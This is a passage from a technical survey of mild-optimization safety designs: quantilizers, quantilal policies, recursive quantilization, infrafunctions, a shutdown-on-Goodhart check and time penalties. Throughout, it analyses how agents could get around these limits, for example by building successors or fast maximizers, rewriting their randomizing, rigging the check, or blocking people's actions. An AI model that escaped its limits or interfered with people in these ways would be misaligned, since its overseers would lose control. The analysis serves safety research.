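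The limits don't multiply if each choice carries a separate risk of harm. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 unrelated errands, and people have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on each. Their total risk is about 0.1 percent, and a 0.1-quantilizer's is at most about ten times that, or 1 percent. This requires the errands to be unrelated, because if early choices take the agent into situations that people rarely reach, the base distribution may be much less safe there.

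### Choosing a whole policy at once

The obvious remedy is to quantilize once, over complete policies, before the task begins. Each policy then counts as a single action, so no sequence of steps can be more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. Carey used this approach to apply the theory to multi-step games, treating the return from a whole game as the reward.

The drawback is that one small allowance has to cover the entire task. Suppose an agent has 100 independent errands, and people do each one well half the time.

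| Method | Errands done well, on average | Limit on the density ratio of a whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate people | 50 | 1 |
| Quantilize the whole task, q = 0.1 | about 59 | 10 |
| Quantilize the whole task, q = 0.01 | about 63 | 100 |
| Quantilize each errand, q = 0.1 | 100 | 10^100 |

People do all 100 errands well by chance only about once in 10^30 attempts, so an agent that quantilizes over the whole task needs a q of about 10^-30 to do it reliably. The agent could also quantilize each step separately, with the q values for the steps multiplying to the overall q. For an overall q of 0.1, it can discard only the worst 37 percent of options at each of five steps, or the worst 2 percent at each of 100 steps, so on long tasks it behaves almost like an imitator.

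The agent must also keep to the policy it has drawn, because the limit rises from 10 to 100 if it stops halfway and quantilizes again over what remains. The rule does not discourage this. An agent that has drawn a disappointing policy will usually expect more proxy utility from a new draw, so the designers have to make the first draw binding.

### Successors of the same kind

A quantilizer can also get a second draw by building a successor. Suppose one person in ten would hand the trading account to a colleague, and one colleague in 1,000 would crash the market. The probability of a crash by this route is one in 10,000. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks delegation first will certainly delegate. If it delegates to another 0.1-quantilizer, which ranks the crash first, the probability of a crash is one in 100, which is 100 times as high as when people make both choices.

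This is consistent with Taylor's theorem, which compares the agent with people making the same choice in the same world. If people who delegated also had to use a 0.1-quantilizer, their own risk would rise to one in 1,000, and the agent's would be ten times that, which is within the theorem's bound.

In the example, both agents use human behavior as their base distribution. A successor might instead use its predecessor's behavior, as can happen when developers train a model on an earlier model's best outputs. If both agents rank the options the same way, the successor keeps the top tenth of the top tenth, so it is exactly a 0.01-quantilizer relative to people. In the earlier trading example, where one trader in 1,000 would crash the market, the first agent crashes it 1 percent of the time, the second 10 percent, and the third always.

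Such a line of agents is reflectively stable in the sense that every agent in it samples from the top tenth of a base distribution. But the line loses the property people cared about, that nothing becomes more than ten times as likely as it would be with a person in charge.

To preserve an overall q across successive choices, an agent would have to treat q as a budget and pass on only what is left. With an overall q of 0.1, an agent that uses a q of 0.5 for its own choice can give its successor a q of 0.2, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The ordinary rule doesn't track this budget. A successor with a fresh q of 0.1 will usually score higher on the proxy than one with 0.2, so the ranking favors the less restrained successor.

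### Kosoy's quantilizer for long tasks

In 2018 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy found a way to avoid compounding on long tasks by assuming more about how harm accumulates. The agent acts in a finite Markov decision process, a model with a fixed list of states and actions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state s has a known reward R(s) and a hidden, nonnegative penalty P(s). The agent also has a reference policy σ, such as how a person would behave.

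The key assumption is that the penalty adds up over time in the same way as the reward. Total harm then depends on how much time the agent spends in each state, and the order of the states makes no difference. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later moments counting for less. If the hidden penalty averages at most 1 under the reference policy, and η sets how heavily it counts, Kosoy proved that the worst case for π is

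E_π[R] − η × max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)

The first term is the average reward and the second is η times the largest density ratio. The agent picks what Kosoy calls a quantilal policy, one that maximizes this guaranteed value. As an invented example, suppose η = 1 and a trader can freely choose each day to do nothing, make an ordinary trade worth 5 or make a reckless trade worth 10.

| Policy | No trade | Ordinary trade | Reckless trade | Average reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
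|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate people | 50% | 40% | 10% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Quantilal policy | 0% | 80% | 20% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Maximize reward | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The quantilal policy makes reckless trades twice as often as people do, whether the job lasts five days or 5,000. It matches an ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.5 in this example because the trader can divide its time in any way. In most environments, the agent can't divide its time so freely. For example, a robot whose goal is to spend all its time at the market must still spend some of it on the road, so the best policy can't be found simply by taking the top fraction of a ranking.

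The guaranteed value is also a lower bound on true expected utility if η is the average amount by which the proxy overrates the results of the reference policy and these errors, too, add up state by state. This bound is at least as high as the guarantee for the reference policy, since the agent can always imitate that policy.

Harm that depends on a combination of steps breaks the assumption unless the states record the combination. For example, if buying any one of several chemicals is harmless but owning all of them is dangerous, the model needs a separate state for owning them all. It also needs separate states for dangerous successors. If the model has states for "a maximizer is running", and people spend 0.1 percent of their time in them, an agent whose largest ratio is 2 spends at most 0.2 percent of its time there, however many harmless steps lead up to it. The limit gives no such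 protection if the model does not distinguish a computer running a maximizer from one running a spreadsheet. Designers could make each complete history a state, but the number of states would then grow enormously, and the agent would again be quantilizing over whole sequences.

Finding a quantilal policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. If the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, it can use the same rule at every step, based only on its current state, though the rule may involve randomizing. Kosoy first showed how to approximate such a policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy 2018) then showed how to find one exactly. The method uses a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, to find the best share of time for each pair of state and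 action, giving no time to states that the reference policy never visits. In each state, the agent then chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share of the time spent in that state.

### Whether the agent would change its policy midway

Kosoy's proofs treat planning as a game against an opponent who sets the hidden penalties. In the trading example, the opponent's best choice is a penalty of 6 for a reckless trade, 1 for an ordinary trade and 0 for staying out. The average penalty under human behavior is then 0.1 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, as the rules require, and both kinds of trade are worth 4 after the penalty.

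An agent that uses these penalties to judge policies for the whole task gains nothing by changing its policy, whether by rewriting itself or handing over to a successor. But it could also make reckless trades every day at no loss, since they too are worth 4. The guarantee would then fall to 0, because the opponent could raise the penalty for reckless trades to 10. The agent has a reason to keep randomizing only if it continues to judge policies by their worst case.

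Judging by the worst case can cause a different problem if the agent recalculates partway through. Kosoy notes that the worst penalties depend on where the agent starts. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the market opens. When it opens, people make a risky trade, worth 15, one time in ten and otherwise do nothing. Let r be how many times as often the agent makes the trade as people do, and let η be 1 again.

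- Before the toss, the average reward is ½ × 0.1r × 15 = 0.75r and the worst penalty is r. The guaranteed value is −0.25r, so the agent does best to imitate people, with r = 1.
- If the market opens and the agent starts again from there, the average reward is 0.1r × 15 = 1.5r and the worst penalty is still r. The guaranteed value is 0.5r, so the agent makes the trade every time, with r = 10.

The new calculation leaves out the fact that, before the toss, the hidden penalty could average 2 on the days when the market opened, as long as it was zero on the others. An agent that remembered this would get 1.5r − 2r and go on imitating people. Sally the Satisficer made much the same mistake on the game show when she applied her original threshold after the situation had changed. A successor that inherits the agent's goal and its value of η, but not its history, will make this mistake by default.

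### Quantilizing over designs

Kosoy's agent still needs a trusted reference policy and a value for η. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, has explored whether a system could learn such things for itself. His 2018 idea is called recursive quantilization. If designers don't know a safe base distribution, the system has to search for one, and a search that optimizes hard can exploit mistakes in the standard guiding it. So the system should quantilize that search too, which requires another safe distribution, and so on. Demski suggested learning a single distribution to serve at every level, a general sense of which ways of doing things are not suspicious. At first the system would hardly optimize at all and would mostly ask people questions.

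Demski gave the idea a formal model in *Learning Normativity* (2020). The essay is about learning standards that nobody can state perfectly, such as correct English, which native speakers recognize without being able to list all the rules. The system works with designs that have four parts: an output, such as a plan; a value function for scoring designs; a distribution of designs thought to be safe; and a fraction, q. One level of the recursion goes as follows:

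1. Draw three designs at random from the current pool.
2. Use the first design's value function, the second's safe distribution and the third's fraction.
3. Rank the designs in that safe distribution by that value function.
4. Draw a new design from the top fraction.

The new designs form the pool for the next level. Each design depends on three from the level before, so a tree with five levels starts from 243 draws. The aim is to reach a stationary distribution, a pool that another level would not change. People could then use the plan in any design drawn from that pool.

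The process is not guaranteed to converge, and Demski expected "lots of crazy fixed points" among the pools it could converge to. People would steer it by marking outputs as bad, which would lower the system's confidence in every starting pool that tended to lead to those outputs. The only known way to do this is to build a very large tree and run it many times.

*Learning Normativity* set nine criteria for such a system, and by Demski's own account the model failed two of them. It could not reinterpret feedback, because each piece of feedback had a fixed effect even if the system later learned that the person had meant something else. It also did not allow feedback on the whole process, because nothing evaluated the starting pool. Malign designs in that pool could choose harmless-looking successors that contained subtle bugs and then disappear, so people who later examined the stationary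 pool would find no malign designs to mark down. People could remove particular designs from the starting pool by hand, but the system would not learn to recognize similar ones.

*Recursive Quantilizers II*, which Demski published a few weeks later, replaced the designs with question-answering systems. People supply the first safe distribution and the first scoring function, and quantilizing with these produces a pool of systems. Each later round draws two systems independently, asks one for a scoring function and the other for a safe distribution, and quantilizes with their answers. No system scores itself, so a system from a separate branch of the tree has a chance to catch its mistakes.

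Demski argued that this version meets both failed criteria. The first round takes people's feedback literally, so they can always rule out a system by marking it down, including one that fails to penalize bad systems. Later rounds can detect when a piece of feedback was a slip or a figure of speech.

The full tree is far too large to compute, so Demski proposed training a model that needs less compute to approximate the pool after each round, then building the next round on that model. Demski claimed, without proof, that this would converge to the desired equilibrium if the approximations were perfect. In practice people would also add feedback during training, and a partly trained system might ignore that feedback on matters where it was highly confident they were wrong.

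### What remains unproved

The main gap is the lack of a bound on risk. If the safe distribution has a probability c of catastrophe, one round of quantilizing raises this to at most c/q. The bound is c/q² after two rounds and c/q³ after three. With c at one in a million and q at 0.1, it reaches 100 percent after six rounds, but the recursion is supposed to continue until nothing changes.

Demski hoped that each round would make the systems better at recognizing catastrophes, so that c would fall faster than the rounds added risk. A commenter on the post suggested requiring each new system to halve the chance of catastrophe. If c halved every round, the total risk over any number of rounds would be at most 2c/q, or one in 50,000 in this example. But earlier systems would have to estimate that chance, and one bad estimate could invalidate all the later ones. Demski did not see how to show that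 the improvement would be large enough.

Random errors may also build up, because either a poor scoring function or a poor safe distribution is enough to spoil the next system. Suppose 1 percent of the systems in a pool are bad, and a new system is bad whenever either of the two it depends on is bad. The share of bad systems roughly doubles each round at first, reaching about 28 percent after five rounds and more than 99.9 percent after ten. If the scoring removed three-quarters of the bad systems each round, the share would halve instead. Demski describes this as starting inside a basin of attraction, where each round corrects more errors than it introduces. The safe distribution has to start the system in that basin.

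It may not be able to do that. Many other sets of values are probably as coherent as the intended ones and could preserve themselves equally well. If one system in a million had the intended values and one in 100,000 had some other coherent set, q would have to be about one in a million to select systems with the intended values, and c/q would be at least 10. The wrong systems should score worse because they fit people's feedback poorly, but the c/q argument doesn't use scores.

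The same comment proposes sampling only small modifications of the current system and stopping when none is clearly better. This could work even if catastrophic designs were common overall, as long as they were rare close to a good design. But "close" is hard to define, because two systems might give nearly identical answers even though one of them would approve a successor with the opposite values. A measure of closeness would therefore have to compare the systems' successors too, then the successors of those, and each added comparison makes suitable modifications harder to sample.

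### Whether a fixed point is mild

At a stationary distribution, the designs in the pool choose successors by their own standards and produce the same pool again. This is close to reflective consistency, but it does not imply mildness. If a design's safe distribution contains only that design, a pool made up entirely of its copies is stationary, because every draw yields another copy, whatever the value function and fraction. This holds for any design, including a ruthless maximizer.

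At a fixed point, the pool has the same distribution before and after a round, so the density ratio from one round to the next is 1, the lowest it can be. The ratio relative to the distribution that people originally supplied could still be a million or more. The system would look perfectly restrained when compared with the previous round, because that baseline has shifted too.

Mildness would survive only if the scoring functions rewarded systems both for being mild and for passing mildness on. Mildness would then be part of what the system values, and people would have to teach it well enough to last through every round. Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point, partly for this reason and partly because each round redefines good reasoning from scratch. Nothing ensures that the rounds agree, so someone might be able to offer the system a series of bets that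 it would accept one at a time but be certain to lose on overall.

A commenter argued that any safety plan of this kind needs a property that each version of an AI passes on to the next, and recommended choosing a simple one. For example, each version could return to a safe default outside a list of approved situations, and the list could grow over time. For a quantilizer, this property might be a total limit on the density ratio, always measured against the original human distribution. With a total limit of 1,000 and a q of 0.1 per round, the recursion would have to stop after three rounds, whether or not it had reached an equilibrium.

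## Infrafunctions, a kind of goal under which randomizing is worth keeping

A limit on the density ratio protects people only while the agent keeps it, and an agent that can edit its own code may have a reason to remove the limit. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (Diffractor, 2023) states this problem in a general form and proposes a kind of goal under which the agent does better by continuing to randomize.

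### Why an ordinary goal works against randomizing

Suppose an agent with an ordinary utility function U takes each action a with probability Q(a). The expected utility of this mixture is the sum of Q(a)U(a) over all actions, which is a weighted average of their utilities. This average can't exceed the utility of the best action in the mixture, and it equals that utility only if every action in the mixture has the same utility.

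Therefore, no mixture is better than its best component. In the trading example, a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected profit of 8.9, which would rise to 100 if it stopped randomizing and always crashed the market. If it judges its own code by expected profit, it will make this change. An agent that randomizes to imitate people has the same incentive. But a quantilizer will seldom act on this incentive if such rewrites are rare under its base distribution.

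Diffractor's post shows that not every alignment method based on random behavior must fail as agents get smarter. The argument that they all must, which the post gives first, assumes that the agent has a single utility function, but an agent can have a different kind of goal.

### Two ways to define an infrafunction

An infrafunction replaces the single utility function with a set of utility functions. The agent scores each mixture by its lowest expected utility under any function in the set.

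Suppose a drinks machine doesn't know whether its owner likes tea or coffee. Under one utility function, tea is worth 10 and coffee 0, and under the other, the values are reversed. Always serving the same drink scores 0, because the owner may dislike it. Tossing a coin scores 5, because its expected utility is 5 under both functions. The machine therefore strictly prefers the coin toss, and rewriting itself to serve only tea would lower its score.

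The other definition, which doesn't mention utility functions, is that an infrafunction gives every probability distribution a score and is concave. This means that a blend of two distributions never scores less than the average of their two scores, weighted in the same proportions as the blend. Under ordinary expected utility, the blend scores exactly that average, so a graph of the scores is a straight line. The graph of an infrafunction can curve like a hill, with its peak at a blend.

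Diffractor proved that the definitions are equivalent, apart from some technical conditions. Getting from the set to the hill is easy, because each utility function gives a straight line, and taking the lowest line at each point gives a hill. Getting from the hill back to the set is harder. Diffractor's *Infrafunctions Proofs* uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about separating convex sets, to show that for any point just above the hill, some straight line passes below the point without cutting into the hill. The lines that stay above the hill are the utility functions in the set.

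A strict preference for mixing breaks the independence axiom, an assumption of expected utility theory. Under the axiom, an agent that is indifferent between tea and coffee must also be indifferent between either drink and a coin toss between them. Some researchers don't consider breaking it a mistake, and Scott Garrabrant, who works on the foundations of agency, has come to reject the axiom. A commenter on Diffractor's post interpreted the concave score as a capacity for compromise, since an agent that gets at least half the benefit from having its way half the time can make deals with others.

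### How quantilizing follows from a worst case

To get a quantilizer, Diffractor uses the set of all utility functions V that satisfy

Σ γ(a)|U(a) − V(a)| ≤ ε

Here γ is the base distribution and U is the proxy. The agent assumes that U is a corrupted copy of the true utility function and that the average error under γ is at most ε. It assumes nothing else about the true function and cannot repair the corruption.

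An action with base probability γ(a) can be worth up to ε/γ(a) less than the proxy indicates. As in Taylor's optimality theorem, the worst case puts the whole error on the action with the highest density ratio, which gives

score of Q = expected proxy utility − ε × largest density ratio

The theorem implies that a quantilizer maximizes this score. Diffractor credits the result to Taylor and to Kosoy, whose *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* contains a result of the same form.

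Diffractor's version allows the proxy to underrate actions as well as overrate them. Errors in both directions count toward the same ε, so hidden benefits can't permit larger hidden harms, as they can in Carey's analysis.

As an example, take four actions with a base probability of 1/4 each. Their proxy utilities are 10 for A, 8 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D.

| Mixture | Expected proxy utility | Largest density ratio | Score, ε = 0.25 | Score, ε = 1 | Score, ε = 5 |
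|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | 4 | 9 | 6 | −10 |
| A and B equally | 9 | 2 | 8.5 | 7 | −1 |
| A, B and C equally | 6.33 | 1.33 | 6 | 5 | −0.33 |
| All four equally | 4.75 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.75 | −0.25 |

At ε = 1, the agent does best with an even mix of A and B, which makes it a 0.5-quantilizer. If it rewrote itself to maximize U, it would always take A, and its score would fall from 7 to 6. Maximizing some other utility function would be no better, because a maximizer normally settles on one action and no single action scores more than 6. This agent therefore has a reason to keep its algorithm, whereas *Embedded Agency* objected that a quantilizer has no special reason to do so.

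The reason to randomize depends on the size of ε. Below 0.5, the agent trusts its proxy enough to take A every time, and above 4.75 it trusts the proxy so little that it imitates the base distribution. An agent that could lower its own ε by studying its designers might therefore study them until it was confident enough to maximize. Diffractor avoids this by treating the corruption as permanent. The agent in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) also keeps the same uncertainty about its goal for as long as it runs. This preserves the randomizing but prevents the agent from using later feedback to correct its goal.

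### Other assumptions about the error

Diffractor's Lp-ball theorem generalizes this result to other ways of measuring the error. For an exponent p of at least 1, let the set contain every V for which

(Σ γ(a)|U(a) − V(a)|^p)^(1/p) ≤ ε

A larger p gives more weight to large errors, so for the same ε it is a stronger assumption about the proxy. The theorem gives the score of a mixture as its expected proxy utility minus ε times the size of its density ratios. This size is (Σ γ(a)(Q(a)/γ(a))^r)^(1/r), where 1/p + 1/r = 1. The best mixture then has the form

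Q(a) = k × γ(a) × max(U(a) − b, 0)^(p−1)

where b is a cutoff and k makes the probabilities add up to 1. Three cases are easy to interpret. The last column applies them to the four actions with ε = 2.24.

| p | What the agent assumes is at most ε | What the score subtracts | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average error | ε × largest density ratio | A and B half the time each |
| 2 | Root-mean-square error | ε × root-mean-square density ratio | A two-thirds of the time, B one-third |
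| Infinity | Largest error | ε | A every time |

With p = 1, every action above the cutoff gets the same boost, which is quantilizing. With p = 2, the boost is proportional to how far the action is above the cutoff. The cutoff in the example is 6. A is 4 above it and B is 2 above it, so the agent takes A twice as often.

With p equal to infinity, the proxy might overrate any action by ε, so the worst case subtracts the same amount from every mixture. The score is then linear in the mixture's probabilities again, and the agent maximizes. Uncertainty about the goal therefore makes randomizing worthwhile only if the worst case subtracts more from concentrated choices than from spread-out ones.

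Diffractor proved the formula for the score rigorously, but argued for the best mixture only at what *Infrafunctions Proofs* calls "a physics level of rigor". The argument is that moving a tiny amount of probability between two actions in the best mixture can't raise the score, so adding a tiny amount to either action must change the score equally.

Diffractor did not know which set of utility functions would make an agent follow a softmax rule, under which an action's probability grows exponentially with its utility. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, had already worked out a set for agents that pay a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, a common measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Such an agent takes action a with probability proportional to γ(a)exp(βU(a)), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Writing d(a)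 for the amount by which the proxy overrates action a, the errors it guards against are those with

Σ γ(a)exp(βd(a)) ≤ 1

This makes a big difference for rare disasters. No single term can exceed 1, so the proxy can overrate an action by at most ln(1/γ(a))/β. If building a maximizer has a base probability of one in a million and β is 1, the worst case is only about 14 units of unseen harm, compared with a million in the quantilizer's set with ε = 1. Both agents have a reason to keep randomizing, but the softmax agent's caution rests on the assumption that rare actions are never very harmful.

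A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* said that almost any method of restraining an agent's policy is optimal for some worst-case problem. It is therefore fairly easy to find an infrafunction that makes a given kind of randomizing stable, but much harder to show that its assumption about the error is true.

### Whether the agent would rewrite its goal

An agent that prefers a mixture must also be willing to act on the result of the random draw. Suppose the agent with ε = 1 tosses a coin, intending to take A on heads and B on tails, and no utility function in the set depends on how the coin lands. If the coin comes up heads and the agent applies the scoring formula from scratch, taking A scores 6 and tossing again scores 7, so it tosses again. It would do the same after every toss and never act.

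Diffractor's solution is to update the infrafunction. After the agent has seen a history h, it replaces each V in the set with

P(h) × (value of what follows h, according to V) + (value V expects from the histories without h)

The last term is a constant, the contribution to the expected value of V from the branches that did not happen. In the coin example, the worst cases are that the proxy overrates A by 4, so A is really worth 6, or overrates B by 4, so B is really worth 4. The planned choice of B on tails contributes 4 (half of 8) in the first case and 2 (half of 4) in the second.

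| After heads | If the proxy overrates A | If the proxy overrates B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 7 |
| Toss again | 3.5 + 4 = 7.5 | 3.5 + 2 = 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Take B | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 |

The agent now takes A, as it had planned.

The dynamic consistency theorem makes this general. It applies to any fixed environment, history h, and plan for all other histories. If the agent continues after h by optimizing the updated infrafunction, its overall policy scores at least as high under the original infrafunction as it would if the agent optimized any other goal, including an ordinary utility function. This is because the updated score of a plan for what follows h equals the original score of the whole policy that contains the plan, so a plan that maximizes one also maximizes the other.

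An agent with an infrafunction therefore never expects to gain by becoming an ordinary maximizer. It may still be indifferent to the change, because "at least as high" allows ties, and a tie is enough for a satisficer to change its goal. The theorem also assumes that a new goal affects the world only through the actions it leads to, as does the simplest tiling theorem of Demski and colleagues.

However, the right choice now depends on what the agent would have done in histories that never happened. If it had planned to take A on tails as well, it should take B after heads, which would score 7 instead of 6. Diffractor calls this dependence undesirable. It could also require a lot of computation, since 20 yes-or-no observations give more than a million possible histories. A successor would need to inherit the constants along with the goal, because if it received only the original set, it would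 go back to tossing the coin.

Recent work suggests a compact way to store the constants. Diffractor obtained infrafunctions from infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent considers a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first small learning agent of this kind. The agent keeps a running total for each distribution. When an observation rules out some branches, the agent adds the value of those branches to the total instead of discarding it, so it doesn't have to list every history.

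The agent also chose well in Newcomb's problem. The visible box held $1, and the closed box held $10 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the visible one. Once the agent knew these rules and the predictor's accuracy, it took only the closed box whenever the accuracy was above 55 percent, which is the best policy. Unlike a causal decision theorist, it would have no reason to rewrite itself before playing. But the design so far handles only problems in which each choice is independent of the others. Aryal and colleagues leave longer tasks to future work, so nobody has yet tested whether such an agent keeps its goal throughout a longer task.

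### Keeping the goal and still building a maximizer

Jeremy Gillen liked infrafunctions as a way to describe the goals of mild optimizers, but thought Diffractor had given the wrong reason for their stability. The theorem shows that the agent has an incentive to keep its goal whatever it observes. Gillen did not see how this was necessary for reflective stability, or even strongly related to it, and asked whether an agent that follows causal decision theory couldn't also be stable. A commenter pointed out that such an agent would change itself before facing Newcomb's problem. Gillen accepted this and explained that the original criticism used a narrower meaning of stability, under which an agent is stable if it almost never follows a plan that gets around its safeguard.

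Suppose that, of the four actions, B is "build a machine that maximizes the apple harvest" and the others are ordinary ways of picking apples. At ε = 1, the best mixture is still half A and half B, so the agent builds a maximizer half the time, even though it never wants to change its own goal. This doesn't contradict the dynamic consistency theorem, which compares the goals the agent might optimize and doesn't restrict which actions the best policy contains.

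People are safe in this example only if the error bound is true. Gillen mainly objected that the bound hides most of the difficulty. An ordinary quantilizer would rarely build a harmful maximizer anyway if the bound were true, and an infrafunction agent can build one while still pursuing its goal if the bound is false.

### Goals about policies and goals about histories

Gillen still thought infrafunctions could help with two practical problems, the first of which is getting a bound. Gillen's best guess was to draw simple, conservative boundaries around familiar situations and kinds of policy. Whenever a plan crosses a boundary, the infrafunction includes the possibility of much worse outcomes. A simple boundary needs few examples to learn and is harder to exploit, and designers can discourage entry into some regions more strongly than others. Storing the same information in a quantilizer's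 base distribution would be more awkward.

The other problem is that a realistic agent doesn't have enough computation to compare complete policies before it acts, so it has to plan the next few steps and fill in the rest later. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests choosing a random plan one action at a time, with each probability depending on the actions already chosen. If these probabilities all come from one distribution over whole plans, this is equivalent to drawing the complete plan at the start, and the limits don't multiply as they do when an agent quantilizes each step separately. A commenter doubted that this solves the problem, because plans that divide neatly into parts are rare.

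Infrafunctions might reduce the work if they apply to histories (everything that happens in the world) instead of only to the agent's policy. The agent could then work out as it goes that creating a particular optimizer would have bad consequences. This requires the infrafunction to treat the actions of "child" agents like the agent's own, or to treat unfamiliar states of the world as a warning sign. For example, suppose a child agent guarantees an outcome that ordinary behavior produces one time in a million. The density ratio of that outcome is a million, whichever agent caused it, so the parent's score falls by a million times ε. Gillen expected an agent with such a goal to build only agents that randomize in the same way, because the worst-case calculation that makes its own randomizing worthwhile applies equally to theirs.

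This is the best argument that an infrafunction can preserve mildness as well as the goal, but a goal about histories also covers what people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harvesting robot has a worst-case score of 7 in familiar conditions. There is a 20 percent chance that the neighbors will try a new fertilizer, which would create unfamiliar conditions with a worst-case score of −50. Leaving the neighbors alone scores 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 50 = −4.4. If the robot could block the fertilizer delivery for a 1-point penalty, it would score 7 − 1 = 6, so it has a strong reason to interfere.

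A goal about policies doesn't have this effect, unless interfering with people is allowed or common under the base distribution. People usually leave their neighbors alone, so a policy of blocking the neighbors' deliveries is rare and gets a poor worst-case score. But a goal about policies doesn't save any computation, because the designers already had to work out the consequences of most policies to prove the bound. Gillen thought the incentive to stop people was probably unavoidable in a goal about histories, since a goal that takes account of what child agents do easily extends to everything else that happens.

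### Doubts about randomness and worst cases

Another commenter was uneasy that the design makes randomness essential. They would have preferred another source of mild optimization, though they couldn't think of one, and suspected that an evaluation that needs randomness would be unstable or hard to combine with other parts of a system. The coin example partly supports this suspicion. Whether taking A is right depends on the whole mixture it was drawn from, so another component given only the choice of A can't check whether the agent is behaving properly.

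The same commenter worried that judging by the worst case brings maximizing back in. The agent still searches for the highest score, and the result can be bad if the set of utility functions has the wrong shape. The commenter suggested starting with a probability distribution over utility functions and considering the worst 10 percent of them. If this means averaging over the worst tenth, the result is still an infrafunction, because it equals the worst case over every reweighting of the distribution in which no utility function counts more than ten times as much as before. The agent would be less pessimistic and could still have a reason to randomize.

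Diffractor also showed that geometric averaging, which multiplies utilities together and takes a root, produces an infrafunction when the utilities aren't negative. The drinks machine would again score 0 for either drink alone and 5 for the coin toss. So an agent can have a stable reason to randomize without being programmed to expect the worst. Diffractor could not say, however, which set of utility functions corresponds to geometric averaging.

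Pessimism makes an agent perform measurably worse when most worlds are safe. Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a choice between two slot machines, one of which paid out more often. In "risky" worlds, playing that machine sometimes lost the player 1,000 units. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4 percent, compared with 65 percent for an ordinary Bayesian agent that wrongly believed only 1 percent were risky. When that belief was right and almost all worlds were safe, the ordinary agent's median shortfall from the best policy was 0.4 units, and the infra-Bayesian agent's was 39.6. An agent that judges itself by the worst case won't treat this larger shortfall as a reason to change, but its developers might decide to change it.

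### A conditional goal that needs no randomness

Gillen later proposed a safeguard that works with an ordinary utility function, in *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025). The designers describe what they want in more ways than necessary and hold some descriptions back as a check. An AI that makes coffee might plan only for "the user has hot coffee in five minutes". The designers would then check whether its plan also keeps the building's energy use normal, uses the kitchen kettle and leaves the number of people in the house unchanged. If the plan passes these checks even though the AI wasn't trying to satisfy them, it probably doesn't exploit a loophole.

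A clever planner that knew about the check would treat it as an obstacle. Gillen therefore builds the check into the agent's goal, which is to pursue the stated goal, g, if g is correctly specified and to shut down otherwise. To find out whether g is correctly specified, the agent simulates a planner that pursues only g and believes its plan will be carried out immediately, then tests that plan against the held-back descriptions. Gillen compares this to a medical test, which a patient has no reason to tamper with because the result is useful only if it is true.

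Gillen lists reflective stability as one of the design's advantages. The argument against randomizing does not apply, because the safeguard is part of what the agent wants. Before the test, the agent has no reason to build a successor that pursues g even if the test fails, because the agent places no value on g in that case.

A commenter replied that an agent that prefers some plans to shutting down might try to influence whether those plans pass. Gillen answered that the agent would want a genuine result to know which goal to pursue. This answer holds only if the agent treats the correctness of g as a settled fact, like a past event, and Gillen conceded that specifying such a belief in an advanced AI could be very difficult. As a precaution, the designers could make shutting down worth more than g, so that an agent able to rig the test would rig it to fail. The simulated planner must also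 never suspect that it is in a simulation.

The design is stable but not mild. Once g passes the check, nothing limits how hard the agent pursues it, and the agent may build a maximizer of g to help. The check protects people from that maximizer only if the held-back descriptions would have exposed the harm it does.

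## Penalties on effort and side effects, and the use of helper agents

Gillen's agent checks the goal. Designers could instead keep a maximizer but penalize it for time, effort or side effects, so that at some point extra work adds more to the penalty than it gains. This makes the agent mild only if the penalty also covers the work of its helpers. Otherwise the agent can reduce its penalty by building a helper to do the work.

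### A charge for time

In 2019 Linda Linsefors proposed an agent that chooses a finishing time, T, along with its plan, and maximizes

U(T) − λT

Here U(T) is the utility of the state of the world at time T, and λ is a positive number that the designers choose. U has a highest and a lowest possible value, so the agent never works for longer than the difference between them divided by λ.

Suppose U is the probability that a car is pink, and the agent's score is U minus a penalty of 0.01 for each hour of work. An hour of painting makes the probability 0.99, for a score of 0.98. A second hour, spent checking the paint, would raise the probability to 0.999. That would add 0.009 to U but 0.01 to the penalty, so the agent stops after the first hour, whereas without the penalty it would go on checking.

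Linsefors preferred to penalize physical time instead of computing steps because physical time is "robust under delegation". An agent that hands its calculations to another computer takes fewer steps itself, but the time still counts. However, the penalty depends on how long the work takes, not on how much happens in that time. If the agent could build a fast, unrestrained optimizer that made the probability 0.9999 within half an hour, it would score 0.9949 and prefer that plan. Raising λ makes this worse because it makes speed more valuable.

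A commenter pointed out that the agent might also create a powerful helper and then choose a T close to zero. This would work if U counted outcomes expected after T, so the commenter suggested rewarding only what had been achieved by T. The fast painter would still be worth building under that rule, since it finishes before T.

Linsefors also suggested adding to the AI's score the probability that it is off at time T. It would count as off only if a person who was shown the world at that moment would agree that the AI and all its helpers and successors were off. This takes helpers into account, but only at time T, and an unrestrained optimizer could do anything before then. It also relies on people to recognize helpers, and Linsefors knew of no good objective definition of one.

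### A charge for changing what the agent can do

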